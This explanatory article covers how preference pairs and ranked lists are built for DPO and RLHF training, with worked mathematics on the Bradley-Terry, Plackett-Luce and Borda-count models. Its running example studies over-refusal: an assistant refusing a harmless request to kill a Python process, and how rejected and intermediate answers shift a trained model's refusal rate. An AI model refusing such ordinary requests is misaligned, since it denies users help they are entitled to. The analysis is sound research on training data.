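# Preference Pairs and Ranked Lists: How the Construction of Training Data Shapes What a Language Model Learns

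## How comparisons between answers become training data

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of several answers to a prompt is better. Before this, they train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, and then usually train it further on example answers from people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

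Developers use comparisons largely because they are easy to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are often easier to gather than expert answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper, that people found it hard to score fine differences in quality consistently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists other kinds of feedback, including ratings and written critiques, but comparisons remain the typical kind.

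A data builder turns the raw judgements into training records and decides how many answers to compare, which ones to include and which to mark as worse.

### One prompt and four answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How do I kill a Python process that has stopped responding?" The request is harmless because it asks how to stop a running program written in Python, a programming language. Four models answer, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 5.

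- Answer A gives the right commands for Windows, macOS and Linux and warns about unsaved work. It scores 4.75.
- Answer B gives one correct command for Linux, without explanation. It scores 4.00.
- Answer C mentions that operating systems have a tool for closing programs and suggests searching for the steps. It scores 2.50.
- Answer D apologises and declines to help with killing anything. It scores 1.25.

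The example is invented, but it follows the format of a widely used dataset. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then read the four answers together, to keep its scores consistent, and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Averaging these four scores gives one number per answer.

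Answer C is *partial help*, because it gives the user something useful but less than they asked for. Answer D is a *refusal*, because it declines the request. It is also an *over-refusal*, which is a refusal of a harmless request, usually because the request resembles a harmful one. Here the resemblance comes from the word "kill". Whether a refusal counts as an over-refusal depends on the prompt. If the user had asked how to kill a neighbour's dog without getting caught, a refusal in much the same words would deserve the top mark.

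### Six ways to build the data

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses, the better one labeled *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*. These labels are relative, so the same response B can be rejected in a pair with a better response A and chosen in a pair with a worse response C. A *ranked list* has three or more responses to one prompt in order of preference, though the order may cover only the top of the list. Responses between the best and the worst are *intermediate responses*, such as B and C in a list ranked A, B, C, D.

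The same four scored answers can yield quite different training records.

| Construction | Training record | What the builder discards, apart from the sizes of the score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | B and C |
| Best against a random other | A over B, or A over C, or A over D | Two of the four answers |
| All implied pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | The fact that the six pairs came from one ranking |
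| Best of four | A over the group B, C, D | The order of B, C and D |
| Top two in order | A, then B, over the group C, D | The order of C and D |
| Whole ranking | A, B, C, D | Nothing further |

Tang and Feng (2025) report in *Beyond Pairwise* that academic researchers commonly keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. This gives the clearest contrast, and in this example it always pairs a fully helpful answer with a refusal.

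*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a small chat model built at Hugging Face from the UltraFeedback data. The researchers took the best answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They said this would encourage diversity and make the training task more challenging. A over B is a harder comparison than A over D, since both A and B would solve the user's problem.

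All-pairs conversion turns a ranking into every pair it implies. A list of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six and nine give 36. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked people to rank four to nine answers per prompt, because ranking a batch is faster than collecting the same comparisons one by one. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. In the running example, A is chosen three times and D is rejected three times, while B is chosen twice and rejected once, so training pushes an intermediate response in both directions. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from a prompt in a single training step and averaged over them, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with six.

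Ziegler and colleagues asked raters only to pick the best of four answers, so they read the prompt once for all four and did not have to rank the poor ones. Tang and Feng extend this to a ranking of the top few answers, leaving the rest unranked.

None of the six constructions keeps the sizes of the gaps between scores. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lists, one with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The best answer in the first list is far better than the worst, while the three answers in the second are almost equal. If the builder keeps only the order, the two lists become identical. Some training methods put the gaps back in as weights. The six constructions lead to measurably different models, and the models trained on pairs depend heavily on which answer the builder marks as rejected.

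### Policy, reference model and reward model

The *policy* is the language model being trained. For a prompt x and an answer y, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes exactly that answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it is tiny for all but very short answers.

The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model as it was before preference training. Developers keep a frozen copy and discourage the policy from diverging far from it. A *reward model* is a separate model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score, r(x, y), as a proxy for human preference.

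In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then have the policy write answers and adjust it to raise the score of those answers, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. One is that a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model may get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its answers. Another is that the penalty helps keep the text coherent and on topic.

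### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Fitting scores to comparisons requires a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x. The number e is about 2.718, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(x,y₁) gives the right-hand form. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is 1, and raters should prefer A about 73% of the time.

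To train a reward model, developers take each pair in the data and compute the probability that the model's current scores assign to the recorded choice. The negative logarithm of that probability is the *loss*, the quantity that training lowers. If the chosen response, A, scores 2 and the other response scores 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

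Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF goal of high reward with a penalty for drift, whose exact solution was already known. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that relation for the reward gives

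$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x) \big]$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z(x) is very hard to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula, with each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a ratio, gives the DPO loss:

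$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} \right)$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer (w for "winner") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "loser"). Each term in the large brackets is an implicit score, equal to β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The difference between the two scores is the *margin*. Training averages the loss over all pairs in the dataset.

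For the pair A over D with β = 0.1, a common setting, the reference model might give A a probability of 0.010 and D 0.040. (Real values would be vastly smaller, but the formula uses only ratios.) At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit scores are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the policy gives both answers a probability of 0.020. A's probability has doubled, so its score is 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069, and D's has halved, so its score is −0.069. The margin is 0.139, σ(0.139) is 0.535, and the loss has fallen to 0.626.

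Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the step is weighted by σ of the rejected response's implicit score minus the chosen response's, which is 0.5 at the start of this example and 0.465 after the change. The weight approaches 1 when the policy scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, and shrinks towards 0 as the chosen response's lead grows. With β at 0.1, it shrinks slowly. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the odds of A against D would have to rise to about 3.5 billion times the reference model's odds. Answers hundreds of tokens long can reach that ratio through small changes per token, because those changes multiply.

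### Rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to a whole ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best answer from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. If y₁ is the top answer and y_K the bottom one, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

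The symbol ∏ means the K fractions are multiplied together. In each fraction, the top is the term for the answer picked at that step, and the bottom is the sum of the terms for all the answers still available.

With two answers, there are two fractions. The first is the Bradley-Terry formula. The second is an answer's exponential divided by itself, so it equals 1.

If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The rater picks A from all three with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, and then B over C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, describe an equivalent process that adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each answer's score and then sorts the answers by their new scores.

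Most of the constructions in the table use this series up to different points. A best-of-four record uses only the first fraction, which gives the loss Ziegler and colleagues used to train their reward model. A record of the top two uses the first two fractions, and a whole ranking uses them all. Any of these also works without a reward model, because the DPO substitution for r still applies and Z(x) cancels in every fraction.

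All-pairs conversion works differently. It turns the three-answer ranking into three Bradley-Terry comparisons with probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, whose product is 0.47. This differs from 0.49 because the conversion treats the comparisons as separate events, which allows contradictory outcomes that no single ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

### Learning only from differences

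All of these formulas depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every answer's score multiplies each exponential in the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so no probability changes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set their reward model's zero point separately, by shifting its scores until their labellers' own answers averaged 0. The DPO loss likewise depends only on how much the policy's probabilities change relative to each other. If training lowered A from 0.010 to 0.005 and D from 0.040 to 0.005, A would halve while D fell to an eighth of its original value. A would gain on D by a factor of four, as before, and the loss would again be 0.626, even though the model would be less likely to write the good answer. An answer that appears in no record has no term in the loss. Its probability can still change, because the probabilities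 of all answers sum to one and depend on the same network, but that change isn't based on any judgement of the answer.

The builder therefore chooses which differences the model can learn from. The pair A over D compares help with refusal, but A is also longer than D and contains commands, and the pair doesn't show which of these differences made A better. The pair A over B gives no direct information about refusing, because neither answer refuses. To teach the model that C's partial help is better than D's refusal, the builder needs a record that compares C with D. Of the six constructions, only all-pairs conversion and the whole ranking include that comparison.

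## Theory: how one added answer shifts the trained model

A short calculation gives the model that minimizes the DPO loss on a given set of records. It shows how the trained model changes when the builder adds an answer or swaps one rejected answer for another. The calculation assumes perfect training on unlimited data. Real training stops before reaching the minimum, so the results below are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

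### The ratio of chosen to rejected

Fix a prompt x. Let π_w(y|x) be the share of that prompt's records in which y is the chosen answer, and π_l(y|x) the share in which y is the rejected answer. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that the builder draws the chosen and the rejected answer independently of each other. They show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

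$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": one works out the right-hand side for every answer and divides each result by the total.

Pan and colleagues prove this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, but counting records leads to the same place. Take two answers, a and b. With independent draws, records with a chosen and b rejected make up a share π_w(a)π_l(b) of the data, and records with b chosen and a rejected make up π_w(b)π_l(a). Among the records that compare the two, a therefore wins a fraction

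$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the chosen-to-rejected ratio as the score. The loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's predicted probability equals the fraction in the data. The implicit scores β log(π/π_ref) must therefore equal these logarithms, apart from a constant that all answers share. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the result. The argument does not require the raters to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

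Independence is a strong assumption, though, and some simple datasets violate it badly. Suppose every record compares a refusal with a full answer, and the refusal wins 80% of the time. The refusal's ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the full answer's is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a refusal against a full answer by 16. A direct fit to the same records multiplies them by only 4, matching the 4-to-1 odds in the labels. The formula overshoots because independent draws would pair two refusals or two full answers in 32% of records, while this dataset contains no such pairs.

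Drawing pairs from a large and varied pool of answers brings them closer to independence, but pairing the best answer with the worst does not, because the rejected answer then always comes from the same batch as the chosen one and scores below it. Exact numbers require fitting the scores.

### Where rejected answers matter little

Pan and colleagues use the ratio to argue that the quality of the rejected answers often matters little. Suppose rambling, off-topic answers make up 0.1% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 0.01. If the builder adds more of them to the rejected answers, raising their share to 20%, the ratio falls to 0.005. With β at 1, the trained model gives these answers a hundredth of their former weight in the first case and a two-hundredth in the second, and few users would notice the difference.

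The same change has a large effect on an answer that raters often choose. If full answers make up 30% of the chosen side, raising their rejected share from 10% to 20% cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5, which halves their weight. In both cases, the other answers fall from 90% to 80% of the rejected side. If they shrink in proportion, their ratios all rise by the same factor, and rescaling cancels most of that rise when the answer whose rejected share grew has little weight.

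The argument thus covers only rejected answers that raters hardly ever choose. These usually include nonsense, but not a refusal of a borderline request if a sizeable share of the labels favour refusing. A low β also makes answers' weights in the rest of the range more sensitive to the ratio. At a β of 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a 10% rise in the ratio multiplies an answer's weight by 2.6.

Pan and colleagues add a second argument for the importance of the chosen answers. They consider training in which the chosen answers stay fixed while the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. When β is small, each step is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, with a mild penalty for drifting from the reference model. The rejected answers have almost no effect because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the gradients of their log-probabilities cancel when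 averaged over the policy's own samples.

The ratio formula leads to the same conclusion. If the policy itself takes the place of π_l, training settles where

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_w(y|x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

When β is 0.1, the exponents are 0.91 and 0.09, so the result is close to the distribution of chosen answers. Experiments by Pan and colleagues broadly support this view of the chosen answers.

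### The ideal mix of rejected answers

A builder could also start from the model they want and ask which rejected answers would produce it. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, answer this for the case in which the chosen answers come from the reference model. Writing π* for the desired model, the ideal distribution of rejected answers is

$$\pi_l(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

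This is the ratio formula with π_w set to π_ref, solved for π_l. Won and colleagues derive it differently. They define the *differential information distribution* between two models as the ratio of their probabilities for each answer, rescaled to sum to one. Their condition is that the distribution from the rejected-answer source to the reference model must be proportional to the β-th power of the distribution from the reference model to the target. When this holds, DPO's implicit score is, up to a constant, the only one that recovers the target.

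Suppose the reference model answers a prompt fully 50% of the time, helps in part 20% of the time and refuses 30% of the time. The builder wants 70%, 20% and 10%. With β at 1, the ideal rejected answers are 24.5% full answers, 13.7% partial help and 61.8% refusals. About a quarter of the rejected answers should be full ones, even though the aim is to reduce refusals. If the builder rejected only refusals, the best-fitting model would never refuse this prompt.

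With β at 0.1, the ideal mix of rejected answers becomes 47.5%, 19.6% and 32.9%, close to the chosen answers' 50%, 20% and 30%. Refusals are only slightly more common among the rejected answers than among the chosen ones, but the large exponent in DPO amplifies this difference into the full shift.

Won and colleagues argue that their result resolves a dispute over whether the quality gap in each pair should be wide or narrow. They say the right contrast depends on how far the target is from the reference model. They tested the mathematics on artificial models that choose among a fixed set of classes, using data built to meet the condition exactly. DPO converged to the target and ended closer to it than four other training objectives did. The test confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real preference data come close to meeting the condition. The formula also requires the probabilities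 of a model that nobody has trained yet, so people building datasets can't use it directly.

Pan and colleagues treat rejected answers as secondary, while in Won and colleagues' formula they are decisive. The two results are compatible because they assume different chosen answers. Chosen answers that are better than what the reference model writes provide much of the information about how the model should change. Only the rejected answers can provide that information when the chosen answers are simply samples from the reference model.

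### Adding partial help to a refusal pair

A small example illustrates the effect of one added answer. The prompt is borderline, such as a question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. As before, the reference model answers fully 50% of the time, helps in part 20% and refuses 30%. Each kind of response is treated as a single answer. Raters compare every pair in the data equally often, 80% of their labels agree with the stated order, and β is 1.

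**Refusal over full answer.** The Bradley-Terry model matches the labels when σ(r_refuse − r_full) = 0.8, which requires a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or 1.386. The records determine only this gap, so the individual scores depend on how training moves them. If every answer has its own adjustable score, each step raises one score in the pair by as much as it lowers the other. The refusal ends at +0.693 and the full answer at −0.693, while partial help, which appears in no record, stays at 0.

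The trained probability is proportional to the reference probability times e^(r/β). The multipliers are 0.5 for the full answer, 1 for partial help and 2 for the refusal:

- Full answer: 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25
- Partial help: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- Refusal: 0.30 × 2 = 0.60

The total is 1.05. Dividing by it gives 24% full answers, 19% partial help and 57% refusals.

When partial help ranks first, the order is partial help, refusal, full answer, and the data contain all three pairs. No set of scores fits them exactly. If partial help beats refusal at odds of 4 to 1, and refusal beats the full answer at the same odds, then Bradley-Terry scores imply that partial help beats the full answer at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. In the labels, it does so only 80% of the time.

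The best fit is therefore a compromise. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that a pairwise fit to rankings makes each item's average predicted rank equal its average observed rank. For three answers, this means matching the number of wins. Partial help wins 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 of its two comparisons on average, refusal wins 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the full answer wins 0.4. By symmetry the scores are s, 0 and −s, with

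$$\sigma(s) + \sigma(2s) = 1.6$$

Trial and error gives s = 0.971. The multipliers are e^0.971 = 2.641 for partial help, 1 for refusal and 0.379 for the full answer. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.528, 0.300 and 0.189, which add up to 1.018 before rounding. Dividing each by this total shows that the trained model helps in part 52% of the time, refuses 29% and answers fully 19%.

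**Partial help in the middle.** If raters rank refusal first, partial help second and the full answer last, the three scores stay the same, but refusal and partial help swap theirs. The products are 0.189 for the full answer, 0.200 for partial help and 0.792 for refusal, which total 1.182. Dividing each product by the total gives 16% full answers, 17% partial help and 67% refusals.

Halving β to 0.5 does not change the fitted scores, but it squares every multiplier. For the single pair, the multipliers become 0.25, 1 and 4 and the products become 0.125, 0.2 and 1.2, so refusals rise to 79%. The table lists all the results as percentages.

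| Data, best answer first | Full / part / refuse, β = 1 | Full / part / refuse, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50 / 20 / 30 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Refusal, full answer | 24 / 19 / 57 | 8 / 13 / 79 |
| Partial help, refusal, full answer | 19 / 52 / 29 | 4 / 79 / 17 |
| Refusal, partial help, full answer | 16 / 17 / 67 | 3 / 8 / 89 |

The effect of the added answer therefore depends on where the builder ranks it. Ranking partial help at the top roughly halves the refusals that the single pair would produce. Ranking it in the middle leads to more refusals and makes partial help itself slightly rarer than it was with the single pair, even though raters prefer it to the full answer. Partial help wins one comparison as often as it loses the other, so its score stays at 0 while refusals take a larger share of the total. Full answers do not recover in either case because they lose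 every comparison.

Much of this depends on the preference rate being 80% for every pair. With partial help in the middle, the fitted gap between refusal and full answer grows from 1.39 to 1.94. The pairwise labels for these two answers haven't changed, but each now has a second comparison that pushes its score further from the other's. Labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model would not have this effect. If raters preferred refusal to partial help 67% of the time, partial help to the full answer 67% of the time, and refusal to the full answer 80% of the time, refusal and the full answer would get the same scores as in the single pair, and the trained model would again answer 24/19/57.

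If partial help ranked first, consistent labels of 80%, 80% and 94% would give about 10% full answers, 65% partial help and 24% refusals. Adding partial help would then reduce full answers and refusals by the same proportion, leaving 2.4 refusals for every full answer, as with the single pair. These cases look identical in records that keep only the order of the answers.

### Answers that appear in no record

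In the single-pair case, the probability of partial help fell from 20% to 19%, even though that answer was not in the data. Pan and colleagues have a theorem that a step of DPO training does not change the probability of an answer that is absent from the data. They conclude that DPO can make good answers more likely only if the dataset contains them.

The proof drops terms in the square of the step size, which is reasonable because the steps are tiny. It also treats the log-probability ratio of each answer as a quantity that training can adjust independently, which is a more serious simplification.

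The proof does not rescale the probabilities after the step. In the example, doubling the refusal's weight and halving the full answer's brings the total to 1.05, so rescaling it to 1 lowers partial help from 20% to 19%. Keeping partial help at exactly 20% would give 24/20/56 instead of 24/19/57 (full answer/partial help/refusal), a negligible difference.

The proof also ignores the weights that all answers share, which is a more serious limitation. A training step that makes "I'm sorry, but I can't" more likely as the opening of one refusal also makes it more likely as the opening of refusals that the data never included, and perhaps on other prompts too. Answers absent from the data can therefore gain or lose a good deal of probability, as measurements during training confirm. The theorem holds only for the labels' direct effect.

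### What a ranked list adds

If raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, a ranked list contains no kind of preference information that pairs lack. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this model the pair probabilities determine how often each answer comes first in any larger set. Suppose partial help beats refusal 4 to 1 and refusal beats the full answer 4 to 1. The exponentials of the three scores are then in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so partial help comes first among the three with probability 16/21, or 76%. Without Plackett-Luce or a similar structure, this inference fails, and populations of raters can have the same pair probabilities but differ on larger sets.

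Under Plackett-Luce, the advantage of a list is a more precise estimate of the scores from the same number of rankings. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare two ways of fitting a reward model to rankings of K answers. One fits the whole ranking at once, and the other splits it by all-pairs conversion, as Ouyang and colleagues did. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, as Zhu and colleagues assume, both methods converge to the true weights. With enough data, however, the whole-ranking fit has the smaller error, because the split fit doesn't account for the overlap between pairs. In simulations with up to 500 rankings and three features per answer, the whole-ranking method did better with lists of four, and its advantage was larger with lists of nine.

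Han and Xu quantified the loss by simulating 200 items and 5,800 rankings of three to six items each, and calculating the typical error (standard deviation) of a fitted score.

| What the fit uses | Typical error | Rankings needed to match the whole-ranking fit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking | 0.124 | 1.00 times as many |
| All implied pairs | 0.131 | about 1.1 times as many |
| Top two in order | 0.159 | about 1.6 times as many |
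| Best item only | 0.220 | about 3.1 times as many |

The last column follows from the errors, because the squared error is inversely proportional to the amount of data. Splitting a ranking into pairs increases the error only slightly. Throwing away the order below the best answer increases it far more, though raters also spend less effort on such labels. Han and Xu gave their items similar true scores, and each item appeared in many rankings. An answer in a preference dataset usually appears in only one ranking, so the exact figures may not hold for language models.

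A more precise reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which always picking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the builder collects. This happens because the estimated scores of answers that the data rarely cover can be far too high. Ranking the well-covered answers more fully would not fix this. Zhu and colleagues instead lower the scores of poorly covered answers, and they think the penalty for moving away from the reference model serves a similar purpose.

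Splitting a ranking into pairs, which statisticians call *rank-breaking*, can produce wrong estimates as well as waste data. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) shows that a ranking of only the top m of k answers yields m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs, so the top two of four yield five. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that careless rank-breaking ignores the dependence between these pairs, which can leave estimates wrong however much data one collects. They correct for this by weighting the pairs unequally, according to the structure of the data.

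Han and Xu show that this worry does not apply when the rankings are complete and follow Plackett-Luce and the builder keeps every pair. The split fit then recovers the true scores, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model with those same scores. Bias can enter when the ranking determines which pairs the builder keeps.

The common best-against-worst construction has this flaw. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and raters prefer A to C 88% of the time in a direct comparison. But the builder records A against C only when one is ranked first and the other last. The order A, B, C has probability 0.486 and the reverse order 0.024, so A wins 95% of the recorded comparisons with C. A fit to all the best-against-worst records puts A and C 3 points apart instead of 2. It also stretches the smaller gaps unevenly, from 1 to 1.81 between A and B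 and from 1 to 1.19 between B and C.

Pairing the best answer with a random other one, as Tunstall and colleagues did for Zephyr, avoids this bias. A comes first with probability 0.665 and C with probability 0.090, and in either case the other is equally likely to be drawn as the rejected answer. The odds that A is preferred to C in the recorded pairs are therefore 0.665/0.090, or about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of these odds is the correct gap of 2.

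## Theory: when raters disagree, an extra option can change the winner

The calculations so far assumed that raters share one order of preference and depart from it only by chance. But raters also disagree systematically, as when some want a full answer to a borderline question and others want caution. When they do, adding an answer that nobody ranks first can change which answer training favours most.

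Two different principles are called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed one in 1959 as a description of how people choose, in which the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models have this property because the odds between two answers are the ratio of their exponentiated scores, which doesn't involve any other answer's score. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed the other in 1950 as a requirement that a voting rule rank two options based only on how each voter ranks those two.

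The literature looks contradictory because Luce's assumption and Arrow's requirement share a name. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) objects that current training methods assume independence, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) objects that RLHF violates it. Both are right, because the models make Luce's assumption about each choice, but the scores that training fits to many raters violate Arrow's requirement.

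### Luce's assumption and near-identical answers

Xu and colleagues imagine three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices when they are the only options. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at 50%. But a Plackett-Luce model that scores the three messages equally predicts a third for each, which lowers the share for "dog" even though nobody's preference between dogs and cats has changed.

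This causes a problem when developers fit scores to choices from longer lists. Suppose 60% of raters prefer detailed answers, 40% prefer brief ones, and raters choose evenly between answers of the kind they prefer. Each list holds two detailed answers and one brief one, and each rater picks the best. Each detailed answer then gets 30% of the choices, and the brief one gets 40%. The brief answer's fitted score is therefore higher by log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, and training pushes the model towards brief answers, even though most raters prefer detailed ones.

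The incentive is perverse because a popular kind of answer scores lower when it appears often. For raters like these, Xu and colleagues prove that the kind most raters prefer loses if the share of raters who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the answers in lists that contain both kinds. If the model that writes the lists produces detailed answers 80% of the time, they make up an average of 66% of the answers in mixed lists of four, so they lose even if 60% of raters prefer them. In a mixed pair, each kind is always half of the answers, so the kind most raters prefer wins.

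They found the same failure in a reward model trained on real text. The prompt asked whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who wanted a concise answer 30% of the time and wanted to learn about the question otherwise. These simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw two answers or four. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Each list of four had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, so the GPT-3.5 answer won about 30% of the choices and each GPT-4 answer about 23%. After training on 800 of these lists, the reward model did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

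Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such feedback into pairs might be more robust, but that depends on what the raters recorded. The table uses the list of two detailed answers and one brief one, and assumes that raters order answers at random when they have no preference between them.

| Training record | Fitted odds of a detailed answer against the brief one |
|---|---|
| Best of three | 0.75 to 1 |
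| Best of three, split into "best over each other answer" | 0.75 to 1 |
| Whole ranking, split into all pairs | 1.5 to 1 |
| Whole ranking, fitted at once | 2 to 1 |

The true odds that a rater prefers a detailed answer to the brief one are 1.5 to 1. Splitting the list into pairs helps only if the raters ranked the whole list. If they recorded only the best answer, the data don't show that the detailed answer that lost to its twin would still have beaten the brief one. Fitting the whole ranking at once gets the order right but overstates the gap between the detailed and brief answers.

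Even training on ordinary pairs can fail if the method uses an answer's raw probability as its score, as inclusive learning does. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an idea that the model can word in 10 ways to one it can word in 100 ways. Matching the 60–40 split for each pair of wordings makes each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The preferred idea then gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which can be worded in more ways. DPO avoids this problem because it scores an answer relative to the reference model, which already spreads its probability over the wordings.

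### Pooled pairs and the Borda count

Training on pairs doesn't satisfy Arrow's requirement, however. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry score per answer to pairs from many raters ranks the answers by *Borda count*. This voting rule orders options by their average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each answer that training can set freely.

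At the best fit, predicted wins match observed wins, as in the earlier fit for partial help. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the win rates. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit scores follow the same order.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the consequence with five voters and three colours. Here is the same pattern of votes for three answers to the question about cleaning products.

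| Rank | Three raters | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| First | Full answer | Partial help |
| Second | Partial help | Refusal |
| Third | Refusal | Full answer |

If the data compare only the full answer with partial help, the full answer wins by three votes to two. Suppose the builder adds the refusal and collects all three pairs. Partial help gets two votes over the full answer and five over the refusal, for a total of seven. The full answer gets three votes in each of its comparisons, for a total of six, and the refusal gets two. Partial help now has the highest score, although no rater has changed their preference between it and the full answer, and no rater ranks the refusal first.

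Small differences in score can cause large differences in behaviour. The earlier reference model gives 50% full answers, 20% partial help and 30% refusals. With β at 0.1, perfect training on the single pair changes this to 92% full answers, under 1% partial help and 7% refusals. Perfect training on all three pairs, sampled equally often, instead produces 11% full answers, 89% partial help and almost no refusals.

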